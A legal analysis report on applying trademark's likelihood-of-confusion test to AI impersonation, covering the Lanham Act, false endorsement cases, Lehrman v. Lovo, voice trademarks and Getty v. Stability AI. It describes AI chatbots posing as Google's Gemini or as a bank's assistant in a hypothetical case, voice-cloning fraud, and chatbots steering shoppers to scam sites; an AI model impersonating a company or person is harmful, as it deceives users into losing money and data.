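# Trademark's likelihood-of-confusion test as a legal template for AI impersonation of brands and persons

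## What trademark law protects, and how AI systems impersonate

A trademark is a name, logo, sound or other sign that identifies a product's source to buyers. Trademark law lets the owner sue people whose use of the sign is likely to mislead. The US test for infringement is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether an appreciable number of ordinary buyers would probably be mistaken about who made, sponsors or is affiliated with a product. Courts developed the test in cases about labels, packaging and shop signs. AI systems can now cause the same kind of mistake in conversation, by posing as a company's customer assistant or speaking in a real person's voice. In this report, AI impersonation means an AI system, or content it generates, presenting itself as coming from or approved by a real company or person (the target) without permission.

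The Lanham Act of 1946, the federal trademark statute, defines the term "trademark" to cover any word, name, symbol or device that a person uses to identify his goods, distinguish them from other people's and indicate their source, "even if that source is unknown" (official text on GovInfo). A buyer need not know which company makes a soap, as long as the sign on the wrapper indicates the same maker each time. A service mark does the same for services such as banking, and the word "mark" covers both.

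Section 32, one of the two sections of the Act that matter most, protects registered marks. As reprinted in the University of Iowa's *15 U.S.C. §1114* (2005), it makes a person liable to the registrant for using a copy or "colorable imitation" of the mark, without consent, in selling, distributing or advertising goods or services, if that use is "likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive".

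Section 43(a) repeats the phrase about confusion but applies more broadly. According to the text on GovInfo, it applies to any word, name, symbol or device, and to any false designation of origin and any false or misleading representation of fact. It covers mistakes about one person's "affiliation, connection, or association" with another, and about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of goods, services or commercial activities. The law firm BFKN describes this as a claim for false association, or passing off, similar to a section 32 claim but not limited to registered marks. Celebrities also bring false endorsement claims under section 43(a). This breadth matters for AI because a chatbot that displays no logo but says it works for a certain bank has made a false representation of fact about affiliation.

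### The elements of a claim

A plaintiff first needs a protectable mark. Under section 32, the registration identifies the mark. Under section 43(a), the plaintiff has to show that the public recognizes the unregistered sign as indicating source. A bank's name will usually meet this requirement easily, but it is much less clear whether a private person's voice can.

The plaintiff must then show that the defendant used the mark in commerce, in connection with goods or services. The Act defines "use in commerce" as "bona fide use of a mark in the ordinary course of trade", and for services it requires that somebody actually render them. This reads like a rule for honest traders who want to acquire rights, and it is an awkward fit for a fraudster who only pretends to offer a service. Both sections impose liability on a "person", which under the Act includes companies and other organisations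 that can sue and be sued. An AI system cannot be sued, so the claim must be against the developer who trained it, the deployer who offers it to the public, or the user who gave it instructions.

The last requirement, likely confusion, decides most cases. The plaintiff need not prove that anyone was misled, only that ordinary buyers probably would be. Judges decide this by weighing factors such as the similarity of the marks and the care that buyers take. Much depends on what the judge assumes an ordinary buyer knows. *When brand distinctiveness is in the AI of the beholder* (De Amstalden and Schafer, 2022) compares two cases about Amazon's search tool. Lush, a maker of bath products, and Multi Time Machine, a maker of rugged watches, had both chosen not to sell through Amazon. A shopper who searched Amazon for either brand saw similar goods from other makers, with no notice that the brand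 was missing. In 2014 an English court found that Amazon had infringed Lush's mark. In 2015 a US appeals court, after first ruling the other way, found for Amazon on nearly the same facts.

The two countries' laws may explain some of that difference, but De Amstalden and Schafer attribute most of it to opposite findings about how people deal with a clever search engine. The English judge thought the average consumer does not understand how such tools work and does not need to. The American judges thought clear labels on the results were enough, however the shopper had reached them. An AI system that talks to people in the first person makes the problem harder, because there is even less settled experience of what an ordinary person takes such a system to be.

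### Why the law forbids confusion

Lawyers usually say trademark law has two purposes. According to the Reporter of Decisions' summary of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), reproduced on Justia, trademarks help consumers pick the products they want or avoid the ones they don't, and they help producers collect the financial rewards of a good reputation, usually called goodwill. The summary calls confusion about source trademark law's "cardinal sin" because it harms both interests. The buyer gets the wrong product, and the trademark owner loses the sale or is blamed for someone else's product.

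De Amstalden and Schafer observe that trademark law responds to human limits. Buyers have little time and imperfect memories, and a familiar sign spares them from investigating every purchase.

Usually one rule protects both customers and trademark owners, but deceiving customers and harming owners don't always go together. Someone who knowingly buys a cheap copy of a luxury handbag has not been deceived, yet the copy may still erode the maker's reputation. Conversely, a false identity may badly deceive a person while harming its real owner very little. Section 32 gives the claim to the registrant, not the misled customer, so the customer's protection depends on the company having a reason to sue. This works well when both have been harmed, but poorly otherwise.

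### When the mistake happens

Neither section fixes the moment at which the mistake must exist, and neither confines it to buyers. Congress removed one such limit in 1962, when it struck the word "purchasers" from the definition of "colorable imitation". Courts have recognised confusion at three points along a line that runs through the sale. A pair of trainers will do to mark them:

- **Initial interest confusion** comes before the sale. A sign like a famous brand's draws a shopper into a store, where she learns that the shoes are someone else's and buys them anyway.
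- **Point-of-sale confusion** exists at the moment of decision. She pays in the belief that the famous brand made the shoes.
- **Post-sale confusion** comes afterwards. She knew what she was buying, but people who see the shoes on her feet take them for the famous brand's.

Confusion at the point of sale is the ordinary case, and nobody disputes that it counts. Confusion before or after the sale extends that idea, and courts differ on whether to accept it. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court confirmed on 24 June 2025, in a dispute about logos on trainers, that post-sale confusion is relevant to infringement, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported. The ruling did not settle whether confusion before the sale also counts. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) read it as a sign that judges may look at the whole of a consumer's journey, and advised brand owners to "test the water" with an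 initial interest argument in a suitable case.

All three labels take their bearings from a sale. Many AI impersonations involve none.

### Who is deceived

It therefore helps to sort AI impersonation by the deceived party, meaning the user, third party or machine that forms the false belief.

The most familiar victim is the user who thinks she is talking to a company's assistant when the company has nothing to do with it. *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”*, published by the security firm Malwarebytes in February 2026, described a live website selling a cryptocurrency called Google Coin. Google has no cryptocurrency. A chatbot on the site introduced itself as "Gemini — your AI assistant for the Google Coin platform", beside the sparkle icon of Google's real Gemini assistant and a green light marked "Online". When the researchers asked whether they would get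 rich by buying 100 coins, it replied that $395 would become $2,755 once the coin was listed. They could not get it to name a registered company or a regulator, or to admit that the project might be a scam. It passed harder questions to an unnamed "manager". Buyers paid in cryptocurrency, which they could not get back.

This is an easy case under the elements above. The marks are famous, the site uses them to sell something, and users are still mistaken when they pay. The hard part for Google would be finding a defendant. Checking the web address would not always protect users, either. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that attackers had built a custom chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the genuine ChatGPT website, where it passed for an official OpenAI product and sent people to a page that tricked them into installing malware.

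A third party is someone who never set out to deal with the AI system but encounters its output, such as a cloned voice on the phone or a clip forwarded by a friend. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men accused of using AI to pose as company executives and lawyers in a scheme that took about $129 million, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the men and their accomplices imitated the voices or images of chief executives and of attorneys at major law firms between 2024 and 2026, and so persuaded employees to wire money. The men's extradition is pending, and the prosecutors' announcement does not name the tools.

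The seven counts cover wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, and none involves trademark law. The employees were obeying a voice they took to be their boss's, not choosing between products in a market, which is where trademark law places confusion. But the psychology was similar, because they relied on the voice roughly as a shopper relies on a mark, to tell who was behind the request and so whether they could stop checking.

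Software can also be deceived, as when a shopping assistant mistakes a fake shop for the real one or an AI agent negotiates with an impostor. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all directed shoppers to risky sites, some of which impersonated real retailers. Whether software can be "confused" in the statute's sense is an open question, and the person relying on the software may never see the sign that misled it.

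### The Northgate example

The frauds described so far easily count as deception, because the impostors lied from start to finish and took the money. The question is harder when the defendant is solvent, has something real to sell, and tells the truth in the end, as in the following hypothetical case.

Northgate Bank has registered its name as a mark for banking services. Its advertisements feature a spokeswoman whose voice many customers know. A rival lender licenses an AI model from a developer and uses it to run a support agent, online and by telephone. The agent greets people as Northgate's assistant, in a clone of the spokeswoman's voice. It continues to pose as Northgate's assistant for four messages, then discloses in the fifth that it belongs to the rival and offers a loan. Neither the bank nor the spokeswoman has given permission.

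After the disclosure in the fifth message, some people leave, while others stay and borrow, knowing who the lender is. A few have already entered their account details, which the disclosure does not recover. Some callers record the conversation and share it, and a clip that ends before the fifth message leaves out the correction. Other customers never speak to the impostor themselves. They send their own AI agents to ask about rates, and those agents deal with the impostor on behalf of the customers, who are their principals.

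Anyone who signs a loan contract after the disclosure knows who the lender is, so Northgate cannot rely on confusion at the point of sale, the most secure basis for a trademark claim. It has to argue from what happened earlier, or from how strangers later understood the clips. The impersonation also targets both the bank, which has a registered mark and customers to lose, and the spokeswoman, who has a voice and perhaps a career that depends on people believing she means what they hear her say.

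### Three senses of "template"

The claim that trademark law offers a template for AI impersonation cases can mean three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Using the test as a template can mean applying the existing law directly. Northgate would sue under section 32 for the use of its name, and the spokeswoman under section 43(a) for the use of her voice. Anyone defending this reading has to show that the current wording, as courts interpret it, covers each element: that the sign is a protectable mark, that an identifiable person used it in commerce, and that courts will count a mistake that is cleared up in the fifth message. They don't have to show that the result is good policy. If the elements are met, that case needs no new law.

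It can also mean amending the Lanham Act. Anyone proposing an amendment would have to identify cases that the Act's purposes cover but its text does not, then draft language that covers them without also covering comparative advertising or parody. Congress did something similar in 1999, when it added section 43(d) against people who register or use an internet domain name confusingly similar to someone else's mark. The section dropped the usual tie to commerce in particular products, so liability arises "without regard to the goods or services of the parties". In exchange, Congress required a bad-faith intent to profit from the mark and gave courts nine factors for judging it, including an intent to divert consumers from the owner's site by creating confusion about source. An amendment for AI impersonation would probably need a similar limit. Bad faith would be easy to find in the rival lender,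 but much harder to find in a developer whose model took on a bank's name unprompted.

Using the test as a template can also mean borrowing its structure for a separate rule on AI. Such a rule would still require a protected sign of identity, an unauthorised use and a probable mistake, judged from the viewpoint of a standard observer, but it could drop the requirements of a sale and goodwill. Its advocates would have to show that the test still gives usable answers without them. The average consumer is a reasonable guide to how people choose shoes, but it is not clear who the standard observer should be when an accounts clerk takes a call that appears to come from her chief executive. Advocates would also have to explain why the wrong should be confusion rather than simply lack of consent. In September 2026 the law firm Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?* described a growing number of state laws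 that impose civil or criminal liability for AI-generated content that replicates a person's likeness or voice, so a borrowed confusion test would have to add something to existing rules.

De Amstalden and Schafer judged in 2022 that the existing trademark framework was flexible enough for most of the changes that AI shopping assistants would require. They thought the rest was better left to dedicated AI regulation, on the model of the European Union's AI Act, than to new trademark rules. In effect, their answer to this choice was to apply existing law where it fits and legislate elsewhere, with little amendment. But they were concerned with assistants that, in their account, sidestep trademarks more than they violate them, for instance by choosing goods without regard to brand. An impersonator relies on the association with a brand that trademark law exists to protect, so their reason for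 looking outside trademark law is weaker for the rival lender than for a shopping assistant.

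## Which identities count as marks: companies, celebrities and private persons

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), a case about voice actors, Judge J. Paul Oetken treated the need for a protectable mark as the first question under section 43(a). For people, this is often the hard question. A claim over the cloned voice could therefore fail before a judge considered confusion, even if the rival lender's agent fooled every customer who called it.

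"Northgate" doesn't describe banking, so the name can work as a mark from the day a bank starts using it. A descriptive name such as "Online Savings Bank" becomes a mark only once buyers recognize it as one company's name, which lawyers call secondary meaning. Evidence of secondary meaning includes advertising budgets, consumer studies, sales, press coverage, other people's attempts to copy the name, how long the company has used it, and whether it was the only one using it. A bank of any size can usually produce most of this evidence.

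An impostor can also copy a company's assistant without using the company's name. It might reproduce the chat window's layout, the greeting and the cheerful tone. The company would then have to rely on trade dress, the overall look and feel of a product, and its position would be weaker. Oetken notes that trade dress plaintiffs have to say precisely what they claim, and that courts always require secondary meaning when the claim is to a product's design. Buyers tend to see a design, such as the penguin-shaped cocktail shaker in an example he borrows, as useful or attractive rather than as a sign of who made the product. Customers may see a friendly chat style the same way. Northgate can avoid this argument because the rival's agent gives the bank's name, but the spokeswoman can't avoid it that way.

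### False endorsement

A person's face doesn't normally show who made a product, so courts had to decide whether a person's identity could count as a mark. They did so mostly in disputes over advertisements. The four best-known cases mix the Lanham Act with state law, chiefly the right of publicity, which lets a person control commercial uses of her identity. That right usually applies whether or not anyone is confused, so only the Lanham Act rulings bear directly on the confusion test.

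In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a video rental chain had put a Woody Allen lookalike in its advertisements. A federal judge in New York found for Allen under section 43(a) because customers were likely to think he had endorsed the chain. She did not decide his claim under New York's privacy statute because it was unclear whether a photograph of another man could be Allen's "portrait or picture".

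*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) is usually the first case people mention about copied voices, but it was decided under state law. When Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler as possible. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is a wrong under California law, but it did not rule on confusion under the Lanham Act.

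In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court considered a corn chip commercial in which a singer imitated Tom Waits's gravelly voice. Waits won on the California claim, and the court also held that imitating a distinctive voice can support a false endorsement claim under section 43(a). It cancelled his separate Lanham Act damages only because they duplicated the state award. *Waits* is therefore the better authority for a federal claim over a voice.

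*White v. Samsung* (1992) took the broadest view of what can identify a person. Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board like the one on Vanna White's television show. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim under California's publicity statute because the robot was not her "likeness", but it let a jury hear her common-law publicity claim and her Lanham Act claim. For the Lanham Act claim, it explained that the "mark" in a celebrity endorsement case is the celebrity's persona. It found only that a jury might conclude that viewers were likely to be confused.

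In the three Lanham Act cases, the defendants were selling something other than the celebrity's voice or face, and they used the celebrity's identity rather like a signature at the foot of the advertisement.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Lovo sold subscribers access to cloned voices through Genny, its text-to-speech software. According to the complaint, a Lovo employee using an anonymous account on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid the actor Paul Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings meant only for internal research. A Lovo co-founder, also using a screen name, had paid Linnea Sage $400 in 2019 for what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. The two later heard a podcast narrated partly in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They found that Lovo was offering his clone as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". They sued in May 2024, and Lovo moved to dismiss. In ruling on such a motion,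 a judge has to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

Lovo argued that the Lanham Act cannot protect a voice. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that the Act covers any "name, symbol, or device" and that courts had already protected images and personas. He saw no reason to exclude voices. He relied partly on *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films* (2008), in which an appeals court in another circuit had read that phrase to include a sports broadcaster's voice.

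Lovo next argued that the plaintiffs were not celebrities. Oetken replied that the Act requires likely confusion, not fame. A completely anonymous face could not support the claim, because buyers would not think a stranger was endorsing anything. But Lehrman and Sage had alleged that people in their trade knew their voices and sought them out, and that was enough at this stage.

The actors lost because the judge found that their voices did not work as marks, a point Lovo had barely argued. He admitted that celebrities fit the idea of a mark awkwardly, because a star's identity is both the sign and the thing for sale, so he treated the endorsement cases as something of an exception. He declined to extend that exception to the actors, whom clients hire for their tone, timbre and delivery, and whose recordings the clients then own. One of the actors' supporting witnesses had written that cloning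 "waters down the actor's product", and the judge italicised "product". Because the voices were the service itself, they could be marks only if they were primarily significant as brands, and the complaint had not alleged facts that would show this secondary meaning.

Oetken cited *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), a decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court above his own, to show that fame would not have helped. MacMillan had published a baseball calendar with three photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth's daughters sued on their registration of his name for playing cards, writing paper and envelopes, and on an unregistered right in his likeness. They lost on both because the pictures, though everyone recognised Ruth, showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who published it. In a 1981 case, however, a court denied Elvis Presley's estate a mark in his image generally but thought that one pose,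 in a jumpsuit with a microphone, probably was a mark, because advertisements had used it to promote his shows.

Oetken found no mark, so he did not consider whether the actors had shown likely confusion. People who heard the podcast had told the actors that anyone would mistake the clone for Lehrman, but this evidence did not count toward the false association claim.

Rebecca Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, suggests a neater way to separate the actors from the celebrities. In an advertising case, she writes, the endorsement is itself a service, and the famous face shows whose endorsement it is. On that view, the celebrity cases need no exception. She sees the ruling as part of a trend since the Supreme Court's *Jack Daniel's* decision, in which judges ask whether anyone used a sign as a mark. She wants them to admit that the answer doesn't depend on evidence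 alone. That seems right, because a voice actor's voice is plainly both a brand and a service, and no survey could settle which it "primarily" is.

Jennifer Rothman (2022) argues in *Navigating the Identity Thicket* that section 43(a) allows a false endorsement claim even if the person has no trademark in her identity, and the section's ban on misleading representations of fact supports her. Oetken read Second Circuit precedent as requiring a distinctive mark even for false endorsement, and the actors did not ask him for an exception. A plaintiff who asked for one, or who sued outside the Second Circuit, might get further.

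The fullest American treatment of cloned voices as marks is one trial judge's opinion on a complaint, and no later ruling has tested it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, records a second amended complaint on 31 July 2025 and a new motion from Lovo, this time against the claim that training the software infringed copyright. The actors' answer, Pollock Cohen LLP's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), addresses only that claim. Lovo then filed for liquidation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), the judge halted the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before he was to hear the motion.

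### The newcomer who sounds the same

Oetken's practical concern was that, if voices were marks, established actors could shut out rivals who naturally sound like them. If a new voice actor happened to sound very like Sage, it is hard to see what would stop Sage from suing her. The Lanham Act does not require knowledge or intent, and the two voices would not have to be identical, since similarity is only one factor among several.

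He added that marks can be transferred. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later successfully sued his granddaughter over her use of his name and likeness. If a voice were a mark, a company might buy it and then sue the speaker for using it.

Lovo took recordings of two particular people and boasted about how close its copies were. Unlike a newcomer, it had no natural voice to protect. But a statute without an intent requirement offers no obvious way to account for these differences. If Sage has a right that stops the cloner, the same right seems to stop the innocent soundalike.

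But judges have faced the same problem with surnames, and there they considered intent. Rothman describes an 1875 case in which New York's highest court refused to let one bell founder named Meneely stop his brother from using the name on competing bells. Nineteenth-century courts generally let people trade honestly under their own names, even when customers were likely to confuse them, but did not protect bad-faith use. A company could not recruit somebody who shared a famous maker's surname and then rely on his right to use it. Rothman reads current law as the same in substance, though surnames can now become marks once they acquire secondary meaning.

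A voice is at least as personal as a surname, and much harder to change. A court could therefore treat Sage's voice as a mark and still let the newcomer work, because she is using her own voice in good faith. Lovo could not claim that excuse for deliberately cloning Sage's voice. The newcomer argument therefore doesn't rule out treating a voice as a mark, provided the court considers good faith when it decides whether a use is excused and not when it decides whether a mark exists.

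Lovo's deliberate copying does not save the actors' claim. MacMillan also printed Ruth's photographs deliberately, but that made no difference because the photographs were the calendar's content. Oetken distinguished an advertiser who pretends to have Woody Allen from a person who works in Allen's trade and happens to look like him. Lovo falls somewhere between the two. It copied on purpose, but it sold the clones under invented names, advertised them as clones, and did not tell subscribers that Lehrman was speaking. The ruling rests on the distinction between a service and a sign of its source, and the example of the newcomer only supports it.

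That distinction favours Northgate's spokeswoman. The rival uses her voice to make callers believe they have reached the bank, not as narration to sell, and this is close to the ordinary use of a mark. But the mark may not be hers. If customers have come to associate the voice with Northgate through years of advertising, the bank has a good argument that the voice identifies its own services, much as a jingle would. She would do better to argue that callers will think she endorses the rival lender, but for that they must know her as a person and not just as the bank's voice.

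### Marks made of a person

Rothman builds a larger theory from four rules, including the one about surnames. The others are that nobody may use another person's identity as a mark, or to suggest endorsement, without permission; that a person's name or likeness is harder to transfer than an ordinary mark; and that a living person's own mark is very hard to abandon. Rothman argues that these rules make better sense if the law has been protecting autonomy (control over one's own identity) and dignity (one's standing among other people) as well as buyers and sellers.

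Her best evidence comes from cases that did not depend on confusion. In 1898 the US Patent Office refused to register "Dewey's Chewies" for sweets because Admiral George Dewey, then a national hero, had not consented. The Lanham Act still bars registration of a living person's name, portrait or signature without written consent, and the objector need not show that any buyer would be misled.

A company has neither autonomy nor dignity in this sense, and Rothman would generally let only natural persons rely on these interests. Northgate could then object that the rival in the phone call was trading on the bank's reputation. Its spokeswoman could object to that and to being made to say things she hadn't said. Rothman would also stop people from selling a mark if the public still takes it to mean that a particular person is doing the work, which addresses Oetken's worry about voices being transferred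 to new owners.

Oetken cites her with approval, but he uses her account to explain why the celebrity cases are special, and then finds that the actors' voices are "clearly separable" from their personalities. Her own test might support the opposite conclusion, because she treats mark and person as hardest to separate in personal services, such as a musician's, and narration is surely a personal service.

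Not everyone accepts the theory. Balganesh (2022), in *Of Autonomy, Sacred Rights, and Personal Marks*, examines how autonomy might justify these rules and finds each justification incomplete or too weak to suffice alone. He also raises the possibility that judges who speak of autonomy have other considerations in mind. Lemley (2019), reviewing an earlier book by Rothman, thinks the right of publicity has grown too broad and too hostile to free speech, and suggests that courts might limit it by treating it as a trademark-like right against deception.

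This disagreement matters for applying the confusion test to AI. If the wrong is deception, a clone labeled as such is mostly harmless, but the label helps much less if the wrong is loss of control over one's identity. Lovo's clones illustrate the difference, because the company told its subscribers the truth about them and the actors still felt robbed, yet Lemley's approach would leave those actors with little legal recourse.

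### Registering a voice

Some performers have tried to strengthen their position by registering recordings and images of themselves as trademarks. Matthew McConaughey holds eight registrations, which his lawyers present as a defence against AI fakes. The best known covers his line "Alright, alright, alright!" from the film *Dazed and Confused*. CFJC Today's *Matthew McConaughey Trademarks 'Alright, Alright, Alright!' To Protect Against 'AI Misuse'* (2026) reports that the entry describes a man saying the three words, with the first syllable of the first two at a lower pitch than the second. Others cover clips a few seconds long of him standing on a porch or sitting in front of a Christmas tree. Taylor Swift's company followed in April 2026, applying to register recordings of her saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor", and a photograph of her with a pink guitar, according to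 the Associated Press' *Taylor Swift files new trademark applications* (2026).

Registration makes part of a lawsuit easier. In *New Celebrity Weapon*, the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman lists a presumption that the mark is valid among the advantages. Lehrman and Sage failed because they lacked that kind of proof. But the presumption covers only what the applicant registered. Three Reed Smith lawyers point out in Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift's 'Bad Blood' With AI Proves Sound Trademarks' Rise* (2026) that a fake Swift who endorses a product without saying "Hey, it's Taylor", or something very close to it, will usually fall outside the mark. A person who clones a voice can make it say anything, and so can easily avoid one registered phrase.

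Babe Ruth's daughters faced the same limit in *Pirone*, where registering his name did not give them rights in every photograph of him. The sprinter Usain Bolt's registered victory pose is more likely to be enforceable, for the same reason Presley's was, and an advertiser who wants to suggest Bolt will probably want to use it.

In *Much Ado About McConaughey*, Buckland and Chelliah (2026) doubt that the registrations add much. Performers have registered names, images and catchphrases for years, and McConaughey could already sue for false endorsement and under the publicity law of Texas, where he lives. They also question whether his marks are valid. Audiences may hear "alright, alright, alright" as a line from a film rather than as a sign of who is selling something, and the studio may have a claim to it. In a case about Tiger Woods, the Sixth Circuit held that a person's image does not generally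 work as a mark, though other courts and the trademark office have been more willing to accept images as marks.

The authors, research assistants to Rothman, suspect that publicity was part of the purpose, and note that McConaughey has invested in ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice clones. Loyola University Chicago's *Alright, Alright, Alright* quotes him as saying he wanted people to know that any use of his voice had his approval. Registration cannot give him control over every use of his voice, because it only lets him object to confusing uses of a few recordings in connection with particular goods and services.

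### People without an audience

A scammer might clone a retired teacher's voice, phone her sister and ask for money. The sister would be as confused as any shopper who mistakes one brand for another, and her mistake would do more harm than most shoppers' mistakes. But the teacher sells nothing, so her voice doesn't identify the source of any goods or services, and on Oetken's approach her claim would fail at the first question. Registering her voice wouldn't solve this, because registration also depends on use in trade. She would have to rely on state law, including the New York civil rights statute under which Oetken let Lehrman and Sage continue.

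Many people fall between the teacher and Taylor Swift. Oetken accepted that recognition "short of celebrity" can be enough, and cited a case in which a European princely family had stopped a distant cousin from promoting his business with the family name. The logic extends to small audiences. Few people would recognize a dentist's voice, but a cloned message recommending a toothpaste could easily persuade her patients that she had endorsed it. The test should be whether the people who hear the imitation know the person, though plaintiffs would have to persuade courts to measure recognition on so small a scale.

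Two recent disputes come from this middle ground. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a judge in California has allowed the former radio host David Greene to proceed against Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* covers a content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY, and who alleges that it then used AI to make a video in which she appeared partly nude. A confusion claim on those facts would be odd, because viewers who thought she was affiliated with EBY would have been right. They would have been wrong about whether she had approved the video, but correcting their beliefs about sponsorship would not repair her real injury.

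Existing trademark law is the wrong tool for the teacher, and a small amendment would hardly help, because requiring a mark is what makes it trademark law. A separate AI rule that borrowed the confusion test would have to replace the mark with something else, most naturally whether the person who received the imitation recognised the voice. That would cover the sister's phone call, but it would also catch the newcomer, because many people sound alike. Limiting the rule to deliberate copies would protect her, as good faith protected the younger Meneely.

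## Who uses the mark when an AI system produces it: developer, deployer or user

A bank with a registered name satisfies the requirement that Lehrman and Sage could not, but it must also show that the defendant used the name. This is easy against Northgate's rival, which wrote the greeting, runs the agent and wants the customers. It is much harder when nobody chose the name, as when a model puts a company's name on its output because the name appeared thousands of times in its training data. The developer, the deployer and the user can then each blame one of the others.

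American courts decide who uses a mark under "use in commerce", though they apply the statutory definition loosely to defendants. Courts in New York ask whether the defendant displayed the mark to consumers "in connection with a commercial transaction". Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied that test to an AI company in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

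Britain's Trade Marks Act 1994 requires use "in the course of trade". The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) explains this as commercial activity aimed at economic advantage rather than a private matter. British judges follow the Court of Justice of the European Union in also requiring that the defendant use the sign in its own commercial communication, which involves active behaviour and some control over the act. A company that only creates the technical conditions for someone else to use the sign does not use it itself, even if it charges for the service.

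### Marks that stay inside the system

Both rules took shape in disputes over online advertising, where companies relied on other people's marks without showing them to anyone. In *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com* (2005), WhenU's software tracked which websites a person visited and opened pop-up ads for competing products. The software's hidden directory included the web address of 1-800 Contacts, a contact lens seller. The Second Circuit found no use in commerce because WhenU neither reproduced the seller's marks nor caused anyone to see them.

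Four years later the same court limited that ruling in *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009). Google had sold the name of Rescuecom, a computer repair company, to competitors as a keyword, so a search for the name brought up their advertisements. Google argued that the name stayed inside its software. The court held that keeping a mark inside a program does not protect a company from a trademark claim. It distinguished WhenU's case partly because Google had offered the mark itself for sale. Rescuecom still had to prove that searchers were likely to be confused.

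The European court, by contrast, held in *Google France* that an advertiser who bought a keyword might be using the mark, but that Google, which stored the keyword and arranged the display, was not. It reasoned the same way about eBay, whose sellers had listed infringing goods, and about Amazon, which had stored a third party's perfume without knowing that it infringed.

A language model also holds brand names internally, in the sense that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) record how people write about those brands. A company that used this information only to sort queries or pick advertisements would revive WhenU's argument, which depends on not showing the name. An impersonator can't make that argument, because it shows or speaks the name. The European distinction between making a communication and supplying the means for one is the part of these cases that is useful for AI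 impersonation. In November 2025 an English judge had to apply that distinction to an image generator.

### How the watermarks got into the pictures

Getty Images licenses photographs and illustrations. Preview copies on its websites carry a translucent grey banner reading "Getty Images" or, on its sister site, "iStock", and only paying customers get a clean copy. Stability AI, an English company, announced the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Some of the pictures the generator produced had what looked like Getty's banner across them.

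Getty had sued mainly over copyright, but it dropped the claim about training before the trial ended because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The trademark claim went ahead, with Getty alleging that ordinary requests sometimes produced pictures bearing its marks.

The two sides' technical experts agreed on why the watermarks appeared in generated images. Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on selections from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of captioned images, and some of those addresses led to Getty's watermarked previews. A model normally learns general patterns, but it may memorise a whole photograph that recurs too often in its training data. If the same watermark recurs on many different photographs, the model can memorise the watermark alone and add it to a new picture, much as it has learned to put clouds in skies. The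 experts cited research that found memorisation of images that had appeared between 200 and 3,000 times.

From version 1.2 onwards, the developers filtered out training images that seemed more likely than not to carry a watermark, but many evidently remained. Stability's staff knew about the problem. Shortly before the first release, an employee reported a watermark in perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. A month after the release, a user warned the company that requests containing "vector art" would very often produce the iStock mark. In March 2023, staff discussed whether watermarks should delay the launch of XL, a later version, and the company removed more watermarked images from its training data.

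Getty then had to prove that each version had shown each mark to at least one real user in the United Kingdom. Its lawyers had produced about a hundred pages of watermarked pictures, but mostly by typing in the captions of Getty's own photographs or rewordings of them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave those pictures almost no weight, because there was no evidence that ordinary users wrote such requests. She accepted the pictures made with the phrases "vector art" and "news photo", which real users had also typed. Together with complaints on Reddit and Stability's own messages, they were enough for versions 1 and 2. The claims over XL and the later version 1.6 failed at this stage. About 2,600 attempts with those versions in Getty's main experiments had produced no watermarks. Separate tests had produced four, three from copied or reworded captions and one from a request that included Getty's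 name.

### Why the developer was responsible

Stability argued that the user makes the picture by typing the request. It said it had supplied a tool and, on the reasoning in the Google, eBay and Amazon cases, had only created the technical conditions for the use of the mark. Its barrister told the judge that the user was completely in control of the model, then conceded under questioning that this was an overstatement.

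The judge found that Stability controlled this particular feature. It had trained version 2 from scratch and chosen the data, and it had taken responsibility for the copies of version 1 that it offered on its own services. It could have removed the watermarked images. She accepted the contrast that Getty's expert, Hany Farid, drew between painting in the image editor Photoshop, where a person places every pixel, and using Stable Diffusion, where a person presses a button and loses control over what comes out.

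It also counted against Stability that the company had insisted no user wants a watermark, since it spoils the picture. The judge agreed, and thought it made little sense to say that users controlled the appearance of a watermark they had not asked for and were trying to avoid. She also rejected the argument that generating a picture is a private act by the user, because Stability was running a business and the watermarked pictures were part of what it supplied.

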